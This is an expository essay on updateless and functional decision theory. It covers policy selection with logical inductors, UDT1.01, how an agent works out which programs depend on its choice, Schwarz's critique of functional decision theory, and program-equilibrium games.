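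The early stage can also exploit a careless predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time. This earns almost $50 more on average than always taking one box.

Policy selection also handles XOR blackmail, in which a predictor sends you a letter demanding money only when either a rare disaster has struck or you would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once you hold the letter, paying is perfect evidence that no disaster has struck, so an agent that conditions on its action pays. The early stage compares the policies of paying and refusing before any letter arrives. The disaster is equally likely under both, so the agent refuses to pay.

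These results all depend on f. One of Demski's examples is an agent whose creator examined its code and ran it only if it would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It will choose to plant if the early stage hasn't yet inferred that the agent exists. But if the designer has given the inductor axioms about the agent or data from the agent's senses, the early stage may already have made that inference, and the agent then has no reason to plant.

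Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it provides no principle for choosing f. A slower-growing f covers easier logical coins, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies and has to take crazier possibilities seriously. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the early stage, but this makes the choice depend on even worse beliefs. When a reader suggested that the agent precommit to ignoring the coin, Demski replied that looking for such cases "at the very beginning" wouldn't work because the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to detect them.

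Demski told Ngo that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about, since an agent can err in either direction. If it ignores too little of what it learns, it can miss chances to cooperate, and if it ignores too much, it can hand control of its actions to beings that we don't think exist.

Policy selection also fails on Troll Bridge when the troll punishes exploratory crossings. According to a proof sketch that Demski had not checked in detail, the agent eventually proves that crossing is bad as long as f keeps growing, and a smaller early stage only delays the proof.

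Once the agent has chosen a policy, it also can't go on thinking about which one to follow. The chosen policy may be sophisticated enough to imitate better ones, but nothing guarantees this. Under a variant called UDT2, the agent decides when it has thought enough. An agent at an early stage of thinking can do much the same by choosing to wait, but only if its beliefs are good enough for it to recognise how bad they are. Demski knew of no way to ensure this.

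When two such agents meet, each gains by committing before the other does. In Slepnev's number game, an agent that commits to 9 before its opponent has thought about the game can expect the opponent to reply with 1. If both agents do this, the numbers add up to 18 and neither gets anything. Demski calls the contest "a race to make the most uninformed decision". By 2019 he doubted that it made sense for agents to be updateless about logical facts, though he still thought they should be updateless about ordinary ones. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he didn't expect a clean division between them.

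If policy selection is the right approach, no single set of probabilities M is correct. Demski suggests that a decision problem has a series of descriptions, one for each amount of computing, and that none of them is more correct than the others. M would then need the module's running time as an additional input.

### Beliefs that an early self can work out later

An agent that defers to its early beliefs will sometimes need beliefs that its early self never formed. The UDT1.01 series therefore replaces a list of early beliefs with an algorithm, which the later agent uses to compute what its early self would have thought about a new question.

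A standard logical inductor can't do this. Traders may base an order for one sentence on the price of any other, so the agent has to calculate all the prices together. The market also prices only a limited number of sentences each day, while the number of questions like "what happens if I take action A in situation h?" grows exponentially.

The proposed solution arranges the market like a hotel with infinitely many floors, where sentences of length n are on floor n. A trader on floor n can use prices only from that floor and those below it, on the same day or earlier. It must also decide in advance how much of its money to leave on each floor and how much to take up to the next. Each price then depends on only finitely many others, so the agent can calculate it when a question arises.

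The early self needs some time to answer, but too much time would let it compute the facts it is supposed to be ignorant of. The series suggests giving it time proportional to the length of the question. The early self might get 12 seconds for the trillionth digit of pi and 15 for the quadrillionth, which is far too little time to compute either digit, so the agent pays. If Omega uses the parity of 206,892,346 as its coin, the early self can see at once that the number is even, and the agent keeps its money.

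This answers how far along pi a digit must be before an agent should pay, but the answer depends on how Omega expresses the problem. If Omega asks for the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" until it reaches a billion, the agent has time to compute the digit while it listens, and it refuses to pay. The series presents this as sensible, since the agent learns the digit in about the time it takes to understand the offer.

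### Measuring the influence of one decision

Even good early beliefs are of limited use if the agent has to compare every possible policy. The UDT1.01 series looks for environments where the agent can evaluate one decision at a time. In these environments, changing the agent's action in one situation shifts the probabilities of earlier or later observations by the same amount whatever the agent does in other situations.

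This makes the environment much easier to describe, because each probability is a baseline plus one adjustment for each situation in which the agent might act. The earlier example with three time steps takes 112 numbers instead of 1,792, and the one with five takes 1,984 instead of about 133 billion.

An influence of 0.03 means that switching the action in one situation changes the probability of an observation elsewhere by three percentage points. To decide whether to defer to its early self, the agent can compare its action's influence on the start of the history with the probability of reaching its present situation. If that probability was 20% and the influence is 0.03, the direct results of the action will usually matter more, and the agent can act much as an updating agent would. This is only a rule of thumb, because the action may also influence other points in the history.

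The comparison also gives a test of whether an agent outgrows bad early commitments. If the ratio of influence to probability averages to zero over a long history, the agent will almost always be free of them eventually. Some environments prevent this. For example, an agent that believes it will suffer terribly if it ever departs from one particular policy will follow that policy forever and never find out whether the belief is true.

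Such threats are limited when the influences on an observation are separate, because the observation's probability has to stay between 0 and 1 for every policy. The influences therefore can't add up to more than 1, so at most 33 situations can each have an influence of 0.03 on the same observation.

But separate influences on probabilities don't guarantee separate influences on utility. In one example, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and nothing if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is

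0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest, at 9/16, when p is 1/4. So whether fighting is a good idea depends on how likely the agent was to fight anyway.

The algorithm UDT1.01 handles this by finding the action that would most improve expected utility if the agent became slightly more likely to take it, and then taking that action outright. The agent fights if it believes that p is below 1/4 and takes the safe reward if it believes that p is above 1/4. An inductor that predicts the agent's behaviour therefore can't settle on an estimate far from 1/4, and the agent fights about a quarter of the time.

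The method looks only at small changes, so it can settle on a policy that is worse than a very different one. The series also makes the stronger claim that, by the agent's own beliefs, adding a little UDT1.01 to whatever it currently does in a situation it can plan for is at least as good as adding a little of any other algorithm. The series describes the assumptions behind this result as "concerningly strong". Its author could not get the algorithm to work with a logical inductor and encouraged others to try.

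### When to act as if one had updated

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the problem of bad early beliefs. They call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything. They want an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it.

They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and every bias is equally likely. Omega asks you for $10 on heads, and on tails pays you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the deciding toss, you watch some demonstration tosses of the same coin. In Version A, Omega considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw. You should then estimate the probability of heads from those tosses and pay if it is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, the estimate is 11/12, so you should refuse.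 In Version B, Omega considers what you would do after every sequence of demonstration tosses you might have seen. Averaged over all biases, the probability of heads is 1/2, so you should pay no matter which tosses you saw.

The right policy uses a piece of information exactly when Omega takes it as given in its calculation. If the same holds for logic, an agent asked to pay based on a digit of pi should ignore its knowledge of the digit when Omega made its prediction without using that knowledge, but it can still use all the arithmetic that Omega takes as given.

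Demski and colleagues express this by dividing an action's expected utility into branches, one for each possible observation. An agent can act as if it had updated on an observation when its action has a negligible effect on the utility of the other branches and on the probability of every branch. For logical uncertainty, it isn't clear what counts as an observation. As an agent thinks, its beliefs change in ways that a list of newly learned facts can't capture, so Demski and colleagues treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation.

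At any time, a logical inductor prices only a finite number of sentences. A sentence that lists all of those prices is much longer than any sentence on the market, so the inductor assigns no probability to having those prices. The 2025 paper describes an unpublished proposal by Eisenstat that adds consistency rules for these long sentences, so that each change in the inductor's prices counts as an ordinary Bayesian update.

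Even then, the agent must judge what would follow from taking a given action while holding a given set of beliefs, and it must extend what it knows about short sentences to these very long ones. Martín Soto proposed that belief in a general claim should carry over to each of its instances, however long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some combination of such rules would let UDT1 work under logical uncertainty. A 2023 attempt by Demski and Soto produced a version of UDT, but the 2025 paper describes it as "not a very good one".

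## Which other programs depend on the choice

However long the module runs, it has to work out which parts of a world program depend on the agent's output. A realistic program would not label those parts.

### A world without a parameter

In an ordinary control problem, someone supplies a formula that gives the outcome for each setting of a control, such as the room temperature for each position of a thermostat dial. Nesov argued in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) that a UDT agent has no such formula. A world program takes no input, so its code alone fixes its result. We can even replace each call to agent() with the agent's code, which leaves a single program in which nothing is labeled as the agent's choice.

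Suppose a program for Newcomb's problem never calls agent() itself. Instead, it calls agent1() to work out the payment and agent2() to decide whether to fill the opaque box. Both are rewritten versions of agent() that always return the same value as the original.

A commenter on Nesov's post suggested replacing the calls to the agent with each action in turn. In this world the agent would find no calls to replace, so both actions would get the same score. Its tie-breaking rule would then determine whether it got $1,000,000 or $1,000.

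A proof-based agent avoids this problem if it can prove both copies equivalent to its own code.

Nesov thought that an explicit parameter could even do harm. In another of his programs, the world takes the agent's action as an input and uses it to compute the payment, but still fills the box by calling agent2(). The problem is the same, but the input can lead the agent to consider the payment and overlook the prediction. He advised plugging the agent's code into the program, ignoring the boundary between them, and working out every dependence from scratch. He called this kind of influence ambient control, because the agent may affect the world from any point where its decision has consequences it can infer.

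No general method can find all of these points. Given any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then returns agent(). The new program returns what the agent returns exactly when Q stops. If a method recognized every rewritten copy, we could use it to determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. So any agent will miss some copies, and an agent with little time will miss many that a slower search would find.

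### Ties that are only partial

A search for equivalent programs would also miss programs that match only part of the agent's output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai mentioned a program S′ that returns just the first bit of S's output. Suppose S returns two bits. The first is 1 if it takes one box and 0 if it takes both, and the second encodes which hand it uses. S and S′ are not equivalent, but if S returned 10 or 11, S′ would return 1. A predictor would therefore need only S′ to determine whether S takes one box or both. Learning that S′ returns 1 would not, however, determine which hand S uses.

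Other programs agree with S on only some inputs. A predictor that matches S only on short inputs would stop matching the agent as the agent accumulated memories and its input grew longer. The module has to detect when this happens, because the agent then has no reason to take one box.

The link between another program and the choice can also be probabilistic. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem has been right 90% of the time. It might compute S's output exactly and then reverse the answer in a random tenth of cases. The chance that the box is full is then 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both, so one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. But the predictor would have the same record if it predicted one-boxing for everybody and 90% of people took one box. The box would then be full whatever the agent did, and taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more than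 taking one. A module given only the record could not distinguish these predictors.

### One story, several programs

Drescher objected that a writer can settle an example by how they code the predictor. In one of his two programs the predictor examines S, and in the other it examines a constant with the same code.

Drescher accepted that the physical structure of a story is usually uncontroversial. He wanted a rule for when two computations in the world should appear under one name in the program. Deciding this may be easy if a single machine carries out both. But the computations might run on different hardware, use different algorithms, and agree only after someone translates the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other.

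The writer also has to decide which facts to give S as inputs and which to build into the program. Suppose you can see the million dollars in the box. If the sight of the money is an input, the module can estimate how the predictor would respond to each output S might return on that input. If the writer builds a full box into the program, the money is there whatever S returns, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

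Dai replied that a real agent would care about all possible world programs. It would find the ones it might be in by checking which call it with its actual memories, including whatever Omega has told it about the problem. The person posing the problem would then no longer select the program. But this check doesn't distinguish between Drescher's two programs, because both can call S with the same memories.

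Another commenter suggested making the agent's strategy an argument of the world program. That removes the ambiguity, but only by writing the dependence into the problem, which Nesov warned against.

Nesov's approach suggests a better reply. S and the constant have the same code, so an agent that reasons about the code can prove that they return the same output and then derive the same consequences from both. An agent reaches different verdicts about them only if it replaces calls and ignores everything else.

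This reply works when the agent can find the proof. If a rewritten predictor is hard to analyze, two accurate programs for the same story can still lead an agent with limited time to different choices. A causal decision theorist can also accept the proof that S and the constant agree but deny that it matters, on the grounds that the two would have disagreed if S had returned something else.

### Drawing the dependence as a graph

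Functional decision theory represents dependence with a graph. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* had already extended causal graphs to represent uncertainty about correlated computations, including the decision-maker. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. Intervening on a node means setting its value directly, cutting the arrows that lead into it, and recalculating everything downstream.

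Yudkowsky argues for adding computations to the graph with an example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, working on the same sum. You could know the complete physical state of both and still be unsure what they will display, but confident that they will display the same number. A graph of physical facts alone can't represent this shared uncertainty, so he adds a node for the answer to the sum and draws arrows from it to both displays.

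MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give functional decision theory an exact form. They connect each decision D to a further node, D̃, for the rule that determines how the agent decides. If U is the agent's utility, the theories score an option in these ways:

| Theory | Score |
|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U given D = d and the agent's observations] |
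| Causal | E[U given do(D = d) and the agent's observations] |
| Functional | E[U given do(D̃ = d̃)] |

Here "do" marks an intervention. In Newcomb's problem, separate paths of arrows lead from the decision rule to the act and to the prediction. A causal agent sets the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule, so the prediction stays the same. A functional agent sets the rule, so the act and the prediction change together.

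The functional formula also leaves out the agent's observations, so the agent takes one box even if it can see the money. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to the missing observations, not to a special kind of causation. A causal agent that set its rule without conditioning on what it saw would also take one box.

Whether causation is physical or logical matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. In a physical graph, the shared code is a common cause of both policies. Intervening on your policy changes what your copy of the code compiled into but not your twin's policy, so you defect. In a logical graph, an arrow runs from your policy to your twin's. The intervention then changes how the code compiles everywhere, so you cooperate. Both graphs represent the same correlation, and an evidential agent cooperates in either.

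The formula gives the module's probabilities once someone has drawn the logical graph, but it doesn't determine where the arrows go. Drescher made a similar complaint about timeless decision theory. He suggested that the theory postulates the favored answer to Newcomb's problem, instead of deriving it, by changing the nodes for all instances of a computation together. He thought this would matter more when the agents were only roughly alike.

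### Links that should not count

Yudkowsky offered Drescher a test for dependence, under which one computation depends on another if supposing an output for the second lets us infer something new about the output of the first. Drescher's 2010 post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* describes a case where this test leads to a bad decision.

You see $1,000,000 in the large box. A simulator has worked out whether you would take only that box on seeing the money. The predictor fills the box if either you would or a distant digit of pi is zero, but not both. Suppose you value the digit being zero as much as a billion dollars. Since the box is full, taking one box implies that the digit is not zero, and taking both implies that it is. By Yudkowsky's test, the digit depends on your choice. You therefore compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,001,000, which includes $1,000 from the small box,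 and take both boxes as if you could choose a digit of pi.

A UDT agent avoids the mistake if its module assigns a probability of 0.1 to the digit being zero, whatever the agent would do. A policy of taking both boxes on seeing the money is then worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, and a policy of taking one is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100. These figures leave out the value of the digit, which adds the same expected amount to each. But the module has to let the simulator's output vary with the agent's policy while holding the digit fixed, even though both are mathematically determined.

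Agreement between two programs can mislead an agent in a similar way. Yudkowsky imagined Omega telling you that you and another player, X, make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. But X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, which wouldn't change if you cooperated. One reader replied that the reason for the match doesn't matter, because only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and mutual cooperation is better. Another compared this to being told that your answer will match a distant digit of pi, which wouldn't let you choose the digit.

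Yudkowsky's tentative rule was that you control X only if the link between you and X was discovered without anyone first computing your decision. The link counts if you read two programs and see that they must agree before you know what either returns, but not if Omega ran both and compared the results. This rule gives sensible answers about the paper, but it requires the agent to track how it learned each fact as well as the fact itself.

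He considered two ways to repair the theory. One was to build a graph of which mathematical facts make others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat facts learned by mathematical reasoning differently from facts learned by observation. Drescher doubted that this distinction would hold up. If you give a conjecture to a theorem prover and read on the screen that it is true, you have observed a physical object and also learned the result of mathematical reasoning.

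Drescher asked why an agent that could construct a graph of mathematical facts would need the rest of the theory, since it could check directly whether taking one box would lead to a million dollars. Dai said that UDT1 takes basically this approach. He thought that a module for mathematical counterfactuals was "both necessary and sufficient", and he didn't see what the additional machinery was for. On this view, a graph is a convenient way to record the module's answers, but it doesn't produce them.

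### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* includes parts of a referee report asking Yudkowsky and Soares for major revisions. Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for the probabilities under an impossible supposition, and they present this as their main open question. Schwarz worries that the question may have no good answer, because he knows of no good models for supposing impossible propositions. Supposing them as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction would not help, since it would let the agent conclude even that the opaque box contained a round square.

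Schwarz also argues that the agent has to stay certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise it couldn't reason about anything. But some of that arithmetic entails that the supposed output is false, so the agent would be certain of some facts while rejecting what they entail. That violates the laws of probability, which undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. The theorem derives expected utility from more basic constraints on preference, and it assumes that a supposition leaves the agent's probabilities coherent. McAllister's definition of the module requires only probabilities over histories, and these can add up to 1 even if computing them meant giving up some arithmetic.

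He also asks how far a supposition extends. Suppose the theory recommends one act in your problem and another in a different problem. If you imagine that it had recommended a different act in your problem, can you hold its recommendation in the other problem fixed? If not, you might choose an act because of the benefits of some other act in some other problem. UDT1.1 answers this for a single agent, because a policy specifies the output for every input, but it doesn't settle what happens to other agents that use the same theory.

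Schwarz gives the example of a person deciding whether to have children. Having them would make this person miserable, but the person would rather have a miserable life than never have existed. The person's father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the person might never have existed, so the theory recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that followers of functional decision theory have much worse lives in this case than followers of causal decision theory.

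That comparison covers only people who exist. The person ranks a miserable life above never existing, so a defender can say that following the theory gets the person what they prefer. Schwarz would reply that the person already exists and that their decision can't change this. The same disagreement arises in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Schwarz admits, when discussing a similar blackmail case, that neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises.

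Defenders can answer the complaint about missing probabilities by pointing out that causal decision theory also takes its graph from outside the theory. However, MacDermott and colleagues explain that a randomized trial could in principle estimate a causal agent's probabilities, by assigning acts to similar agents in a way that no predictor could foresee. No trial can make a fixed function return a different value, so an experimenter can only run a different function and then judge what the result implies about the original.

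### Which function a machine computes

Drescher's remark about translating inputs and outputs raises a further problem, which is that a physical system may not have one correct description as a program. Suppose a predictor is a circuit that lights a lamp when you are going to take only one box, and that box is filled if the lamp is lit. The circuit computes the same function as you do if "lit" means "one box", but the opposite function if "lit" means "both boxes". Nothing inside the circuit determines which reading is right, so if a theory depends on whether the circuit runs your algorithm, that question seems to have no answer.

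In this case, the module doesn't need one. The circuit's output always equals yours under one reading and is always the opposite under the other. Either way, the lamp is lit if you take one box and dark if you take both, so p1 and p2 are the same. Relabeling the outputs changes how the link is described, but not what the agent can infer from it.

The problem is harder when two systems are only roughly alike. Yudkowsky discussed calculators that make errors. If two show 17 and one shows 18, you conclude the answer is probably 17. He thought the principled way to represent this might include uncertainty about which calculation governs each calculator.

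The same idea applies to a predictor. Let w be the probability that it computes your decision function, and suppose that otherwise the box is full with some probability r whatever you do. Then p1 = w + (1 − w) × r and p2 = (1 − w) × r, so p1 − p2 = w. One-boxing is better whenever w is above 0.001, so an agent doesn't need to be even fairly confident about which algorithm the predictor runs.

This is a good reply to someone who says we can't know which function a machine computes. It is weaker against someone who says there is no fact to know, because w is supposed to be the probability of such a fact. Without one, w would have to measure similarity in some other sense, and Yudkowsky's sketch doesn't supply one.

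### Players who want different things

Two players with different goals can't be running exactly the same decision function. Drescher considered a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between himself and Yudkowsky. He thought they shared a more abstract computation, one that leaves out whose points each of them values. He could then reason, without regarding the two of them as the same agent, that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too.

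In the standard version of that game, the abstract computation is enough to determine the choice. If both players must make the same choice, each gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both prefer to cooperate.

In the discussion of McAllister's deontology post, Dai offered a game where this reasoning fails. Two agents are identical except for their preferences, and each knows the other's source code. They choose C or D and can't randomize:

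| | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the module predicts that the players always choose alike, each expects nothing from either option. If it predicts that they always choose differently, each expects 4 from C and 5 from D, so both choose D and get nothing.

Choosing a whole policy solved Dai's copying game because the copies had the same preferences. Here, player 1 prefers the outcome with payoffs 5, 4, and player 2 prefers the one with payoffs 4, 5. Even a perfect account of how each player's output depends on the other's would not give either player a reason to accept a payoff of 4.

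Dai saw no principled way to choose between the two good outcomes. He suspected that the players could reach one only through accidental details of how they were built, and asked whether anyone could show how they would do so, using reasoning that also gave the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma. Nesov replied that an agent can coordinate its future copies before they receive different inputs, but that players in general don't share a past self that could coordinate them. He expected that there was a solution that didn't rely on one, though he couldn't give an example.

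### Programs that read each other

Research on program equilibrium is about games in which players choose programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explains the basic result with a game in which each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. Without programs, each player does better by taking the $1, whatever the other does, so both end up with $1.

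Now suppose both players submit a program that gives the $3 if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise takes the $1. Each receives $3. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that takes the $1, and so would get at most $1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium in which both cooperate.

The proof assumes that the players can see each other's code and have settled on exactly the same text. An extra space in one program would make both programs take the $1. Rewording one as "if the texts differ, take the $1, and otherwise give the $3" would do the same, although the instruction means the same thing. Later programs try to prove what the opponent will do, or simulate it, so that they respond to the opponent's behavior instead of its exact text. Oesterheld says that researchers have an intuitive idea of this kind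 of robustness but usually don't build it into the definition of equilibrium.

The program equilibrium results show that visible code can support cooperation, but they don't provide a mathematical intuition module because they don't explain how an agent should infer a dependence that nobody wrote down. In the basic result, the dependence is explicit because each program reads the other's text and reacts to it. The programs don't weigh the consequences of their outputs, and the players who submit them treat each other's program as fixed when they consider switching.

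It also doesn't determine the outcome of Dai's game. If player 1 submits "return C" and player 2 submits "return D", player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 5, and either would get nothing by switching to the other letter. The same is true if they exchange programs, which gives player 1 5 and player 2 4. Both pairs are therefore equilibria, but the players disagree about which is better.

If the players could randomize and exchange messages, each could toss a coin ten times and announce the results as a binary number. The player with the lower number would choose C and accept the 4. That player would have no reason to break the agreement, since they would get nothing by choosing D as well. The numbers would match only once in 1,024 games, so each player would average almost 4.5. But Dai's version forbids random choices, and the players would still have to agree on the procedure before tossing the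 coins.
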